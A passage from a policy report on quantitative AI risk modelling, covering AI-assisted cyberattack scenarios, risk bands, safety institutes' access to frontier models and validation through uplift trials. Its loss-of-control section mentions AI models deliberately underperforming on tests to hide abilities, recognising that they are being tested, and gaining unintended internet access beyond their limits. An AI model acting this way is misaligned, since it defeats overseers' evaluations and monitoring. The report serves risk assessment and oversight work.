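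The whole calculation uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join quantities and each quantity's probability depends on the quantities pointing to it. In the cyber study, arrows run from the test scores to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of getting through each step and the harm, so entering a higher score changes all of these together. The network can also include alternatives, such as two ways into a building when a thief needs only one. Murray and colleagues still use the AND and OR logic of a fault tree within the network.

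A network could also represent a common cause, such as an attacker's skill, that makes several steps easier at once. The cyber study leaves out such links for simplicity. It also doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, so it includes the crowding that Fabien described only if an expert happens to allow for it.

### What the nine cyber scenarios showed

Murray and colleagues ran each scenario with no AI, with the best AI models of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI model that could reliably solve every task on both tests. The table compares the October 2025 results with the no-AI baseline.

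| Scenario | Attackers | Expected yearly harm with October 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and altered invoices | An amateur | Higher, by the largest multiple of the nine |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | One to three people | Higher |
| Knocking a company's services offline | About ten professionals | Higher |
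| Ransomware against small companies | About ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | About ten professionals | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity company | A leading state-level group | Higher |
| Sabotage of a major electricity company | A leading state-level group | Higher |
| Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | The top cyber unit of a major state | Lower |

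Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and the estimates were higher still for the imagined AI model that solved every task. The gains did not go mainly to weak attackers or to strong ones. No single factor drove them, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest factor. Phishing gained most because the simulated experts thought AI already helped with writing personal messages and gathering information about victims, the two steps that improved in the invented fraud.

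The two falls are odd, since a spy agency that found AI unhelpful could choose not to use it. The simulated experts wrote that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled teams and slow them down, and small losses across several factors multiplied into a larger one. Part of the fall came from how they expressed doubt, because they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the fraud example, narrowing the expert's range from 100–700 to 150–350 would cut the mean from 300 attackers to 250 without changing the best guess. This cause could be found because the estimates were separate. A single total would have shown only that AI appeared to make espionage less harmful.

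The study used two pairs of scenarios to test whether AI lets criminals attack bigger victims. The ransomware scenarios showed no clear sign of this, since the number of groups attacking small companies rose while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For electricity companies, the number of attackers rose more for the large target, but successful attacks rose more for the small one.

In the text, Murray and colleagues give dollar figures for harm with AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The simulated experts' estimates put the most likely yearly harm at about $103 million with October 2025 AI, with 90 percent of the simulations falling between $9 million and $1.7 billion. For an AI model that solved every task, the most likely value was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The difference between the $103 million and the baseline of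 $102 million does not show how much harm AI added, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided curve whose mean is well above it. Murray and colleagues measure uplift by comparing means.

The nine human experts, who estimated only this scenario, expected far more uplift than the simulated experts, in some cases more than ten times as much. The two groups agreed fairly well on the chance of getting through each step, with an average difference under 6 percent. They disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts gave figures up to 70 percent lower. The authors advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and a regulator that did so would have to choose between estimates that can differ by a factor of ten.

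The comparisons within a scenario may be more useful than the dollar total. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the human experts' estimates of harm rose much faster with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, which suggests that an institute with little time should run BountyBench first. The hardest steps for attackers also changed. Without AI, gaining higher-level access on a machine stopped more attacks than moving between machines, but with October 2025 AI the reverse was true. A company deciding where to spend its security budget could use that finding even if the dollar total were wrong.

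### How this differs from thresholds and risk bands

Capability thresholds can miss a large rise in harm. In the invented fraud example, if a developer set its threshold at a doubling of the success rate on any single step, the AI model would not cross it. The success rate rose by a factor of 1.6 on one step and 1.25 on another, yet expected harm more than tripled. A risk model can combine several modest improvements with changes in the number of attackers that no test of an AI model would reveal.

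Thresholds also don't specify how strong a developer's safeguards have to be. Murray and colleagues propose working backward from a limit on harm. If a government tolerated at most $30 million a year in harm from the invented fraud, the uplift could be at most $10 million instead of $46 million. The safeguards would have to remove about 78 percent of the benefit to criminals, and an institute could test whether they do. A threshold is still much easier to apply. A developer can check a test score in days, without recruiting experts or estimating how many criminals there are, and anyone who repeats the test should get about the same answer.

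Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version of PRA for AI in 2025 that sits between a threshold and a full calculation. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the analyst starts from an AI model's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, looks for hazards, and traces how each could lead to harm. The probability of a harmful scenario is then

$$P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misused, if it exists}) \times P(\text{harm, if misused}).$$

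The analyst places the result in a wide likelihood band and rates the size of the harm on a scale from marginal to globally catastrophic. Together, the two ratings give one of ten risk levels.

Multiplying invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 gives a probability of 0.001, or one in a thousand. The real values might be known only to within a factor of several, and a band that covers a factor of ten reflects that uncertainty. The band also makes the estimate less sensitive to small disputes. If a developer put the middle value at 0.1 and an institute put it at 0.15, their estimates would usually fall in the same band.

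Bands hide moderate changes for the same reason. If one band ran from $10 million to $100 million a year, the fraud in the invented example would fall in it both before and after the AI model arrived, and the uplift would not show. That would matter for fraud and ransomware, where harm happens often and an institute can count some of it. For a rare catastrophe with almost no history, nobody may know enough to give an estimate more precise than a band. Murray and colleagues consider the range of scenarios in this approach systematic but potentially overwhelming, and their own method covers fewer scenarios in more detail.

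An institute might do well to use both, with bands for a wide first survey of dangers and a Bayesian network for the few that matter most and have usable data. The NRC does something similar when it screens out minor findings before running a SPAR model.

### Why loss of control has been different

Loss of control means that an AI model acts against its developer's intentions and people can't stop it. Murray and colleagues hoped their method would extend to this danger, since it too involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. But they noted that it has no baseline in the usual sense.

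Without AI the risk is zero, so the uplift is the whole risk. But experts also use the baseline as the starting point for their estimates. In the fraud example, they produced every number in the column with AI by raising a baseline number. Someone who knows that employees believe four false requests in ten can consider how better writing would change that figure. No one knows how often an AI model with certain abilities would try to copy itself to another company's computers, because there is no figure from before AI to start from.

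Biological weapons are a useful comparison because attacks with them are also very rare, but years without one are still evidence about how often they happen. If some kind of attack had a one in ten chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be about 4 percent. Thirty years without an attack therefore make a rate that high hard to believe, which puts a rough upper limit on the rate. There is no comparable 30-year record for AI models with new abilities.

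Test scores are also weaker evidence about loss of control. An AI model might deliberately do badly on a test to hide an ability, and Murray and colleagues warn that the false score would affect every part of every scenario at once. They expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others in the calculation. When the risk is a criminal using the model, an institute can reduce the problem by trying harder to draw out the model's best performance, but for loss of control, whether the model cooperates with the test is part of what the institute wants to find out.

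SaferAI's representative said in the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that the group was pursuing "a very different approach that is more qualitative in nature" for loss of control. That could mean writing out the ways control might fail and examining the defences against each, much as Anthropic does with its eight pathways.

An institute might still be able to put numbers on a few parts of such an argument. Anthropic counted three break-ins in 141,006 cases of unintended internet access, or about one in 47,000, though that rate may not hold outside the tests. If developers kept such counts in a standard way over several years, an institute could begin to estimate how often an AI model oversteps its limits and, separately, how often monitoring catches it. Estimates of how many of those failures would cause a catastrophe would depend on judgment for much longer.

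### What carries over from SPAR models

An institute could reuse most of the parts between scenarios, as the NRC does between plants. Each scenario would use the same names for the stages of an attack and the same scale for rating attackers. The job is simpler than the NRC's in one respect, because the NRC has to model each reactor design's own arrangement of pumps and valves, while one risk model of ransomware could serve for every developer's AI models. The analyst would enter each AI model's test scores and an estimate of how well its safeguards hold, and keep the same assumptions about criminals and victims.

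Pooled data helps here as it does with pumps. No single company suffers enough ransomware attacks to estimate their average cost, so Murray and colleagues take the recovery cost from a survey of many victims by the security company Sophos. Users can still change one assumption and see the effect on the total.

An institute would have no equivalent of a nuclear plant's drawings, because the criminal world isn't a bounded machine with known components. The NRC can simulate whether two pumps would keep a core cool, but an institute can't simulate whether an AI model with a particular test score would help an attacker enough to complete a step. The 560 combinations that Murray and colleagues started from contain only the kinds of attacker, target and method that somebody had already described.

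Companies and criminals also adapt to changes in risk, unlike the pumps in an engineering risk model. If AI made the invented fraud three times as costly, companies would tighten their payment checks and criminals would look for a way around them. The calculation assumes that defences stay the same. Even without AI, the numbers change quickly. The average ransom payment in the Sophos survey fell from $2 million to $1 million in one year.

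## What data would the model need, and can governments get it?

An institute with its own risk model of fraud or ransomware would need up-to-date numbers for every part of the model. Developers hold some of those numbers, governments hold others, and a few are available to anyone with the time and staff to collect them.

| Input | What it feeds in the calculation | Who holds it | Can an institute measure it itself? |
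|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI model can do with its safeguards off | Chance of getting through each step | Developer | Yes, if the developer supplies that version |
| How well the safeguards hold | Share of attackers who get the AI model's full help | Developer | Partly, by trying to break them |
| Usage and abuse logs | Number of attackers and attempts | Developer | No |
| Use inside the company, and incidents there | How often an AI model oversteps its limits, and how often anyone notices | Developer | No |
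| Threat intelligence | Number, skill and aims of attackers | Governments | No, but its own government collects it |
| Records of past attacks and losses | Baseline, and harm per success | Governments and some private firms | No, but its own government collects much of it |
| Public test scores | Chance of getting through each step | Anyone | Yes |
| Expert judgment | Link from a test score to a probability | Anyone who can recruit experts | Yes |

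Governments and developers have mostly disputed the first row, early access to new AI models, but it may not be the most valuable. In the invented fraud, an AI model raised the expected harm from $20 million to $66 million a year, partly by doubling the criminals' success rate to 4 percent. If an institute's tests show only that the success rate is between 3 and 5 percent, the uplift is between $29.5 million and $62.5 million, about a factor of two. If the institute instead knows the success rate exactly, but knows only that between 10 and 90 percent of criminals can get past the safeguards, the uplift is between $4.6 million and $41.4 million, a factor of nine. With these numbers, testing the AI model thoroughly without learning anything about its safeguards would leave the larger uncertainty unresolved.

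### What an institute can measure itself

The AI Security Institute uses four kinds of test. Automated question sets are the quickest. In agent tasks, the AI model acts over many steps, for example to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe what the AI model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Human uplift trials compare people with and without the AI model.

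Only the uplift trials measure the quantity a risk model needs, but they are too slow to cover every danger, so the institute uses them to decide which results on the quicker tests should cause concern. A reference risk model could use trials in the same way, with a trial result replacing the experts' guess about what a test score implies at one or two points on the scale.

Test results tend to understate what a determined attacker could get out of an AI model. AISI's testers try to close the gap by training the AI model further on the task, connecting it to software tools and breaking its safeguards. In *Early lessons*, written before the institute was renamed in 2025, they admitted that they were still far from being able to claim they had found the limit of what a model could do. They also found that an AI model's skill can vary greatly between kinds of hacking. A poor score on one kind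 is therefore weak evidence about how well the model would do at the next step of an attack, so an institute would need to test every step that AI might plausibly change.

How much an institute can measure also depends on how far into the AI model it can see. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describe three levels of access:

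- With black-box access, testers send questions and read the answers.
- With grey-box access, they also see some of the inner workings, such as the probability the AI model gives to each possible next word, and can train it further on their own examples.
- White-box access adds the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the AI model itself), the training data and the developer's internal test findings.

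Black-box testers usually meet the AI model with its safeguards on. If it refuses to help with a phishing message, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the request, and a risk model has separate terms for the two. An institute therefore needs access to at least a version without safeguards, even if it never sees the weights. Hurel and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate risk assessments, and warn that testers who see only outputs may misidentify their causes.

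The paper's list of access types includes even the computers' power and cooling, but it omits usage logs, abuse reports and records of incidents inside the company. An institute could have white-box access and still lack two of the four inputs that developers hold. The paper covers private evaluators of closed AI models, not government regulators, and Google supported the work, so a public body might reasonably ask for more than it lists.

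Anyone can download and examine an open-weight AI model, because the developer publishes its weights. Chinese developers increasingly release AI models this way, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which expects their low cost to speed up adoption around the world. Users can remove the safeguards, so nearly every criminal would get full help, and the uplift in the invented fraud would go back up to $46 million. The institute could examine closely what such an AI model can do, but it would have no logs, because people run the AI model on their own machines.

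Public test scores are free, but they make poor inputs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the problems that 22 specialists listed at a workshop. The best AI models already get close to full marks on some tests, and some models can tell that they are being tested. Developers can train for a test or leave out results that look bad, and they report scores in different formats, which makes them hard to compare. Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the paper, is also the first author of SaferAI's method, so the criticism comes partly from people who use such scores in their own risk models. An institute that ran the tests itself could fix the reporting problems, but the best models would still get close to full marks on some tests.

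Expert judgment can't make up for the missing data either. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without test results or real incidents to start from. A developer that withholds its data therefore also weakens expert judgment, the one input that seemed to be available to everyone.

### What only the developer can see

An institute can attack a developer's safeguards and record how long its testers take to get past them. But developers also watch for suspicious accounts and close them, and a tester who sees only his own account can't judge how well this works on other accounts.

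The institute could estimate the number of attackers with the developer's help, without reading anyone's conversations. Suppose the developer's monitoring flags 40 accounts in a year for the invented fraud. The institute then opens 50 accounts of its own that behave like fraudsters, without telling the monitoring team, and the developer catches ten of them. If monitoring catches real fraudsters at the same rate, one in five, the 40 flagged accounts suggest about 200 fraudsters. Ten out of 50 is a small sample, and the true number could easily be anywhere from 120 to 360, but this is still a far better estimate than an outsider's guess.

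The estimate would miss criminals who use another company's AI model or an open-weight one, and it would count someone with five accounts five times. A single developer can't correct for the first problem because it can't see its competitors' logs. An institute that collected the same two counts from every developer could at least add them up, much as the American nuclear industry pools data on pump failures.

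Incidents inside a company are harder for outsiders to sample. Nobody outside Anthropic could have counted how often its AI models had unintended internet access, so an institute would depend on each developer to report such figures. Former employees are another source, but those who gave evidence to MPs described contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

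### What governments already hold

Governments say little in public about the number of attackers. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has spoken about rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. But a risk model needs more specific data, such as the number of groups and how often they try, and any such figures are probably secret. If so, a developer could dispute the institute's result but not see the number behind it. The NRC avoids this problem with pump failures by publishing the industry averages.

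Incident records are easier to share but harder to interpret. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November 2026 that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. That is more than six times the monthly average for that period. If an institute entered this in its risk model as a sixfold rise in attempts, its estimate of expected harm would also rise sixfold.

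Some of the increase may come from victims who have started to look for signs of AI. It can also be uncertain whether an attack used AI. For example, Burnham said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, had used AI tools, based on the speed and nature of the activity. Jackson and colleagues note that the public databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. They also found that damage estimates differ widely between sources, which makes it hard to test a risk model against past years.

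The baseline is also becoming harder to measure. As criminals come to use AI routinely, fewer records will describe attacks made without it, so Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually have to estimate uplift through trials with recruited volunteers. Institutes would benefit from collecting and cleaning up attack records from 2022 and 2023 while the investigators can still explain them.

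### Britain's voluntary agreements

Britain's access to new AI models has been patchy from the start. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the UK's AI Safety Institute. By May 2024, Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned that some had not done so (*We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). It asked the next government to name the companies that refused and publish their reasons.

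Access then improved. According to a ministerial answer of October 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the institute had tested more than 30 AI models, some before release and some after. It is harder to find out which ones. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest AI models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

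The first sign that the US government might limit access came in the summer, when it put export controls on Anthropic's latest AI models. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that the controls effectively barred people who were not US citizens from using the models. OpenAI's latest AI models went only to a small group of American organisations that the administration had approved. British MPs responded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, warning that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies.

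On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not tested. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and that similar American bodies had received access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. In mid-September the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that Britain "needs access" to AI models from abroad, according to LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese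 AI models*.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Its sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended the request, saying "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company replied when ITPro asked them to confirm the account, so it depends on unnamed officials.

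The two episodes would need different remedies. As far as is publicly known, the decision on Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's own, and a British law could in principle lead a company to decide differently. If the White House did make the September request, a British law would subject the developers to conflicting demands from two governments, and they would probably comply with their home government.

On 12 October Narayan said that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that he did not name all the others, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. It is therefore unclear from his statement whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or the September releases. Narayan acknowledged that access might not last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence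 of any outcome".

An institute running a reference risk model during a gap like this would have to leave out the newest AI model or estimate its abilities from the previous one. It could treat the older AI model's scores as a lower limit and widen the range above them. The estimate would then be vaguest for the AI model people were most worried about.

### What the Commons committee wants to change

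The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on 13 October, including on how they worked with AISI, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to AI models, disclosure of incidents, or action "when public and company safety assessments differ". The NRC can act on such a disagreement by rating a finding yellow against the owner's wishes.

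The committee wants a law in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims, give independent evaluators "meaningful access", and report incidents and near misses. They would also have to reassess a system if its capabilities, safeguards or uses changed materially. The new regulator could require independent verification, pause risky training, and delay or ban a release. The committee leaves it to ministers to decide how much risk society should accept.

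Much of this would help an institute that kept a reference risk model. Near-miss reports would give it something like the NRC's precursor events, and a duty to reassess after changes would help it know when its inputs were out of date. The focus on verifying claims would help less. A rating of "low" gives an evaluator little to verify, and an institute that can ask only for the supporting evidence might never receive the logs and failure counts it needs to make its own estimate. The law would need to specify whether "meaningful access" covers those logs and counts.

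Britain's reach is also limited because, as the committee acknowledges, most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A power to block releases in Britain would give the regulator some leverage over companies that want British customers, but much less over a model that a developer in California uses only internally.

Another parliamentary committee had already asked for legislation. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* pointed out that existing regulators have no power to test AI systems before release either. British law mostly applies when somebody uses a system, which leaves responsibility with the user rather than the designer.

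Ministers haven't committed themselves. Narayan (2026), in a letter to the committee's chair two months before the report, promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government's formal reply is due by mid-January 2027, two months after the report's publication. Burnham's appearance before senior MPs on 30 November gives some idea of the government's direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails he wants other countries to agree on, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Companies could decline, so the institute's position would be the same as in September.

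Burnham hopes to turn the guardrails into an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. An agreement covering access to AI models would deal with the problem of the two governments better than a British law could. But it would need American support, and WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

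### The United States: first in line, but without a legal right

The American centre also works through voluntary agreements. The first two, which NIST announced in August 2024, gave the centre access to major new AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. No federal law requires developers to submit AI models for testing, and state laws such as California's SB 53 don't give the centre access either.

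In practice the American government probably has better access than any other. American bodies had access to Mythos 5.1 when nobody abroad did, and under the policy the official described to Politico, Washington would get every new release first. This advantage depends on the companies' cooperation and the president's interest, and either could change.

It is also unclear how widely the results would be shared. AISI signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart and had begun joint testing by late 2024, so for a while each side could check the other's measurements. A White House that asks companies to keep a new AI model from the British would presumably withhold its own test results too. Under a voluntary agreement, the centre can publish a finding only on terms that both sides accepted, and a developer that dislikes what the centre writes about its AI model can decline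 to renew. Developers have less reason to worry about this because the centre has recently not been publishing its research. But that practice would be bad for a reference risk model, whose value depends partly on other people being able to criticise it.

### The European Union: powers to demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce its powers over developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand the documents they have to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide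 yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers would suit an investigation better than a risk model that runs all year. Under the Act, authorities must state the purpose and legal basis of each request and ask only for data that is strictly necessary. The Commission could probably justify asking once how often a developer's filters fail. A reference risk model needs monthly failure counts from every developer, which would be harder to justify as a compliance check. Developers of AI models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and this is the nearest thing to a regular feed. But the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a developer may not have to report a near miss.

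The Code of Practice goes further for companies that sign it. Hurel and colleagues quote its promise of "sufficient access, information, time and resources" for independent evaluators, including access to AI models without their safeguards where appropriate. Nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. With a published reference risk model, the Commission could define sufficient access as whatever an evaluator needs to fill in the risk model's inputs.

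The EU is weakest on the inputs that governments usually supply. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, and the Commission has no intelligence service that could tell it how many groups are seeking a pathogen. The AI Office can demand the inputs in the table that developers hold, but it would have to ask 27 governments for much of the rest. Britain is in roughly the opposite position, with better access to the government inputs than to the developers' data.

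### How the terms of access shape the estimate

Even an institute with good access works under terms that directly affect its risk estimates, and the most obvious of these is limited time. AISI's early plan had three tiers of testing, and each later tier would start only if the one before it found something worrying. Automated tests would take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with some manual work would take one to two weeks, and full expert red teaming and uplift studies could take several more. The full sequence would have taken more than a month, longer than the three weeks between Anthropic's releases of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. AISI called the plan a work in progress and may work faster now.

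Shorter tests allow fewer attempts, which makes the estimated success rate less certain. Suppose an AI model completes a simulated break-in twice in ten attempts. The estimated success rate is 20 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 51 percent. Twenty successes in 100 attempts would narrow the range to about 13 to 29 percent. Automated tests can often run 100 attempts in a few days, but expert red teamers can't, and AISI says its experts usually try each scenario only once. One success shows that an attack is possible but gives almost no information about how often it would work.

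According to Hurel and colleagues, tests before release also typically use development checkpoints, which are snapshots that developers save while still working on the AI model. The released AI model may be more capable or have stronger safeguards, so the institute faces the NRC's old problem of making its risk model match the plant as built. WSOC-TV reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay the next stage of work on its latest AI model by six weeks to strengthen safety. A delay of that length would help, because it would be long enough for most of AISI's tiers if the institute had the AI model at the start.

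Confidentiality makes the risk model harder to check. The NRC tries to let outsiders reconstruct its results, but an institute that can't say which AI models it has tested can't do that. It could still publish its scenarios, baseline and method, and keep only the company's figures secret. Outsiders could then argue about most of the calculation, and each developer could enter its own numbers to see the result.

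Restrictions on reusing developers' data could harm a reference model more than secrecy. Suppose an institute tries 300 times to get past one developer's bioweapon filter and never succeeds. By a common rule of thumb, the filter's failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. If the same happened with five developers, the 1,500 unsuccessful attempts together would lower that limit to about 0.2 percent. The institute can pool the results only if its agreements let it use one company's data to judge another's, and only if the five filters are alike enough. Developers may object, because a competitor's better result would make their own look worse. But without pooling, the institute would have to assess each developer's safeguards without evidence from the others.

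Developers also have good reasons to worry about what they share. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks from outside testing, including theft of the AI model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after testing ends. Their recommendations include giving testers only the access they need, for a limited time, and sharing as little data as possible. The British government's plan for the assurance industry, which they cite, says that evaluators struggle to get the information they need, partly because of such fears.

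Time limits on access to the AI model would not hinder a reference risk model much, provided the institute could keep the results. It needs to keep only a few hundred numbers, and once it has them it doesn't need the weights. But a file of those numbers would be valuable to any hostile state, because it would show which step stops most attackers, which developer's filters are weakest and what the intelligence services know about the people trying. An institute that held all of this in one place would need security at least as good as the developers', and might prefer to keep the intelligence estimates and the safeguard results on separate systems, with few people able to see both.

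One way to protect the AI model is to keep it on the developer's computers and have testers connect to it there, but the developer can then record every question they ask. It could block those particular questions or train its next model on them, and either would inflate the following year's scores. An institute that accepted this arrangement would have to keep writing new test questions, which takes staff time, or hold some back and use them only once.

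## How far could its figures be trusted?

Even if an institute obtained every number it asked for, it would struggle to show that its total was right. Analysts normally test a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers can do with flood records. But the catastrophes in question haven't happened, nobody keeps good records of near misses, and waiting for the evidence would defeat the purpose of the estimate. The 22 specialists at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues counted validation among the least developed parts of AI risk modelling.

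Nuclear regulators can't check their total risk estimates either. If all 95 American reactors had a core damage frequency of one in 100,000 per year, the country could expect one core damage accident about every 1,050 years. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can check many parts of the estimates, such as pump failure rates, because pumps fail often enough to count. Trust in an AI risk model should therefore depend on how many of its parts people can test.

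### Testing one step at a time

Jackson and colleagues suggest partial validation, which means testing a single component of a risk model when nobody can test the whole model. For example, if the model includes an estimate of how much AI raises a novice's chance of completing a task, a controlled trial can test that estimate.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks in a physical biology laboratory. Hong and colleagues randomly gave about half of them only the internet, and the rest the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters off. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet-only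 group.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half. An institute that entered this result in a risk model would get an elevenfold range from this step alone. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and got a ratio of 1.42, with a narrower interval from 0.74 to 2.62 that still includes no effect.

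Forecasters had estimated the results in advance. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it.

If an institute had put those two forecasts in its risk model, the trial would have shown that 27 percent was far too high for these AI models and these novices. If the true chance of success were 27 percent, four or fewer successes among 77 people would happen in about one trial in a million. But the trial could not show that the forecast uplift was wrong, because the ratio of the two forecasts, 2.25, lies inside the interval. The institute would have corrected its success rate but still would not have known how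 much AI adds to it.

A bigger trial would help, but the size needed grows quickly when few people succeed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, which require only 75 people in each group. If the baseline is instead the 6.6 percent that the internet group achieved, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. Trials are therefore least able to detect an effect on the hardest steps, which are also the steps that stop most attackers.

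The AI models in the trial were at least six months old by the time the results came out in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst that the newest AI models could do.

### Finding the inputs that matter

Sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time, needs no new data. In the invented fraud example, the best guess with AI was $66 million a year.

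| Input | Plausible range (invented) | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 to 700 | $26m to $185m |
| Attempts each per year | 5 to 7 | $55m to $77m |
| Chance of success | 3% to 5% | $50m to $83m |
| Harm per success | $1.0m to $1.2m | $60m to $72m |

An institute with this table could stop arguing with a developer about the average theft and focus on estimating the number of criminals. In real cases, the uncertainty may not come mainly from one factor. When Murray and colleagues analysed their nine cyber scenarios, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm all contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so pinning down one of them would not have narrowed the total much.

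Jackson and colleagues also recommend checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. If they do, the risk model is at least consistent, but it could still be wrong, since every row in the table relies on the same four factors being the right ones.

### What the scenarios leave out

Any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong. Jackson and colleagues think that many current methods may therefore give a lower bound on the total risk.

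Suppose a government will tolerate at most $500 million a year in harm from AI-assisted crime, and its institute has risk models of five kinds of crime. If the models add up to $600 million, the harm exceeds the limit whatever the missing scenarios would add. If they add up to $300 million, the institute has learned much less, because the missing scenarios might add $20 million or $2 billion. Likewise, a developer whose total for all cyberattacks is lower than the institute's total for five kinds would need to explain why, but a developer with a higher total may just have counted more scenarios.

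Nuclear risk models have such gaps too. Only 23 of the 67 SPAR models include fire, yet nearly all of the added risk at V.C. Summer came from fires.

The term "lower bound" can also be too strong. A short list of scenarios makes the total too low, but overestimating the risk from any one scenario pushes the total up, so an institute can call its figure a minimum only if it trusts each entry. Adding more detail to each scenario doesn't solve this. Several workshop participants doubted that the available data justify very detailed risk models, which can look precise even when they are based on guesses.

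Estimates can miss rare disasters even within a scenario that the institute has modelled. Suppose a type of attack costs $1 million 99 times in 100 and $1 billion the other time. The average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $1 million. Murray and colleagues suspect that real losses follow a similar pattern and that experts don't allow for it well. They would model the extreme cases separately, and they note that officials may prefer to know the chance of harm above a certain amount.

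### A SPAR model against Fukushima

The 2011 meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant gave analysts a rare chance to compare a SPAR model with a real accident. *When Model Meets Reality* (Ma, 2013), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, traced the accidents at three reactors through the event trees of a SPAR model for a similar type of American reactor. That model was one of the few SPAR models that also cover the release of radioactive material.

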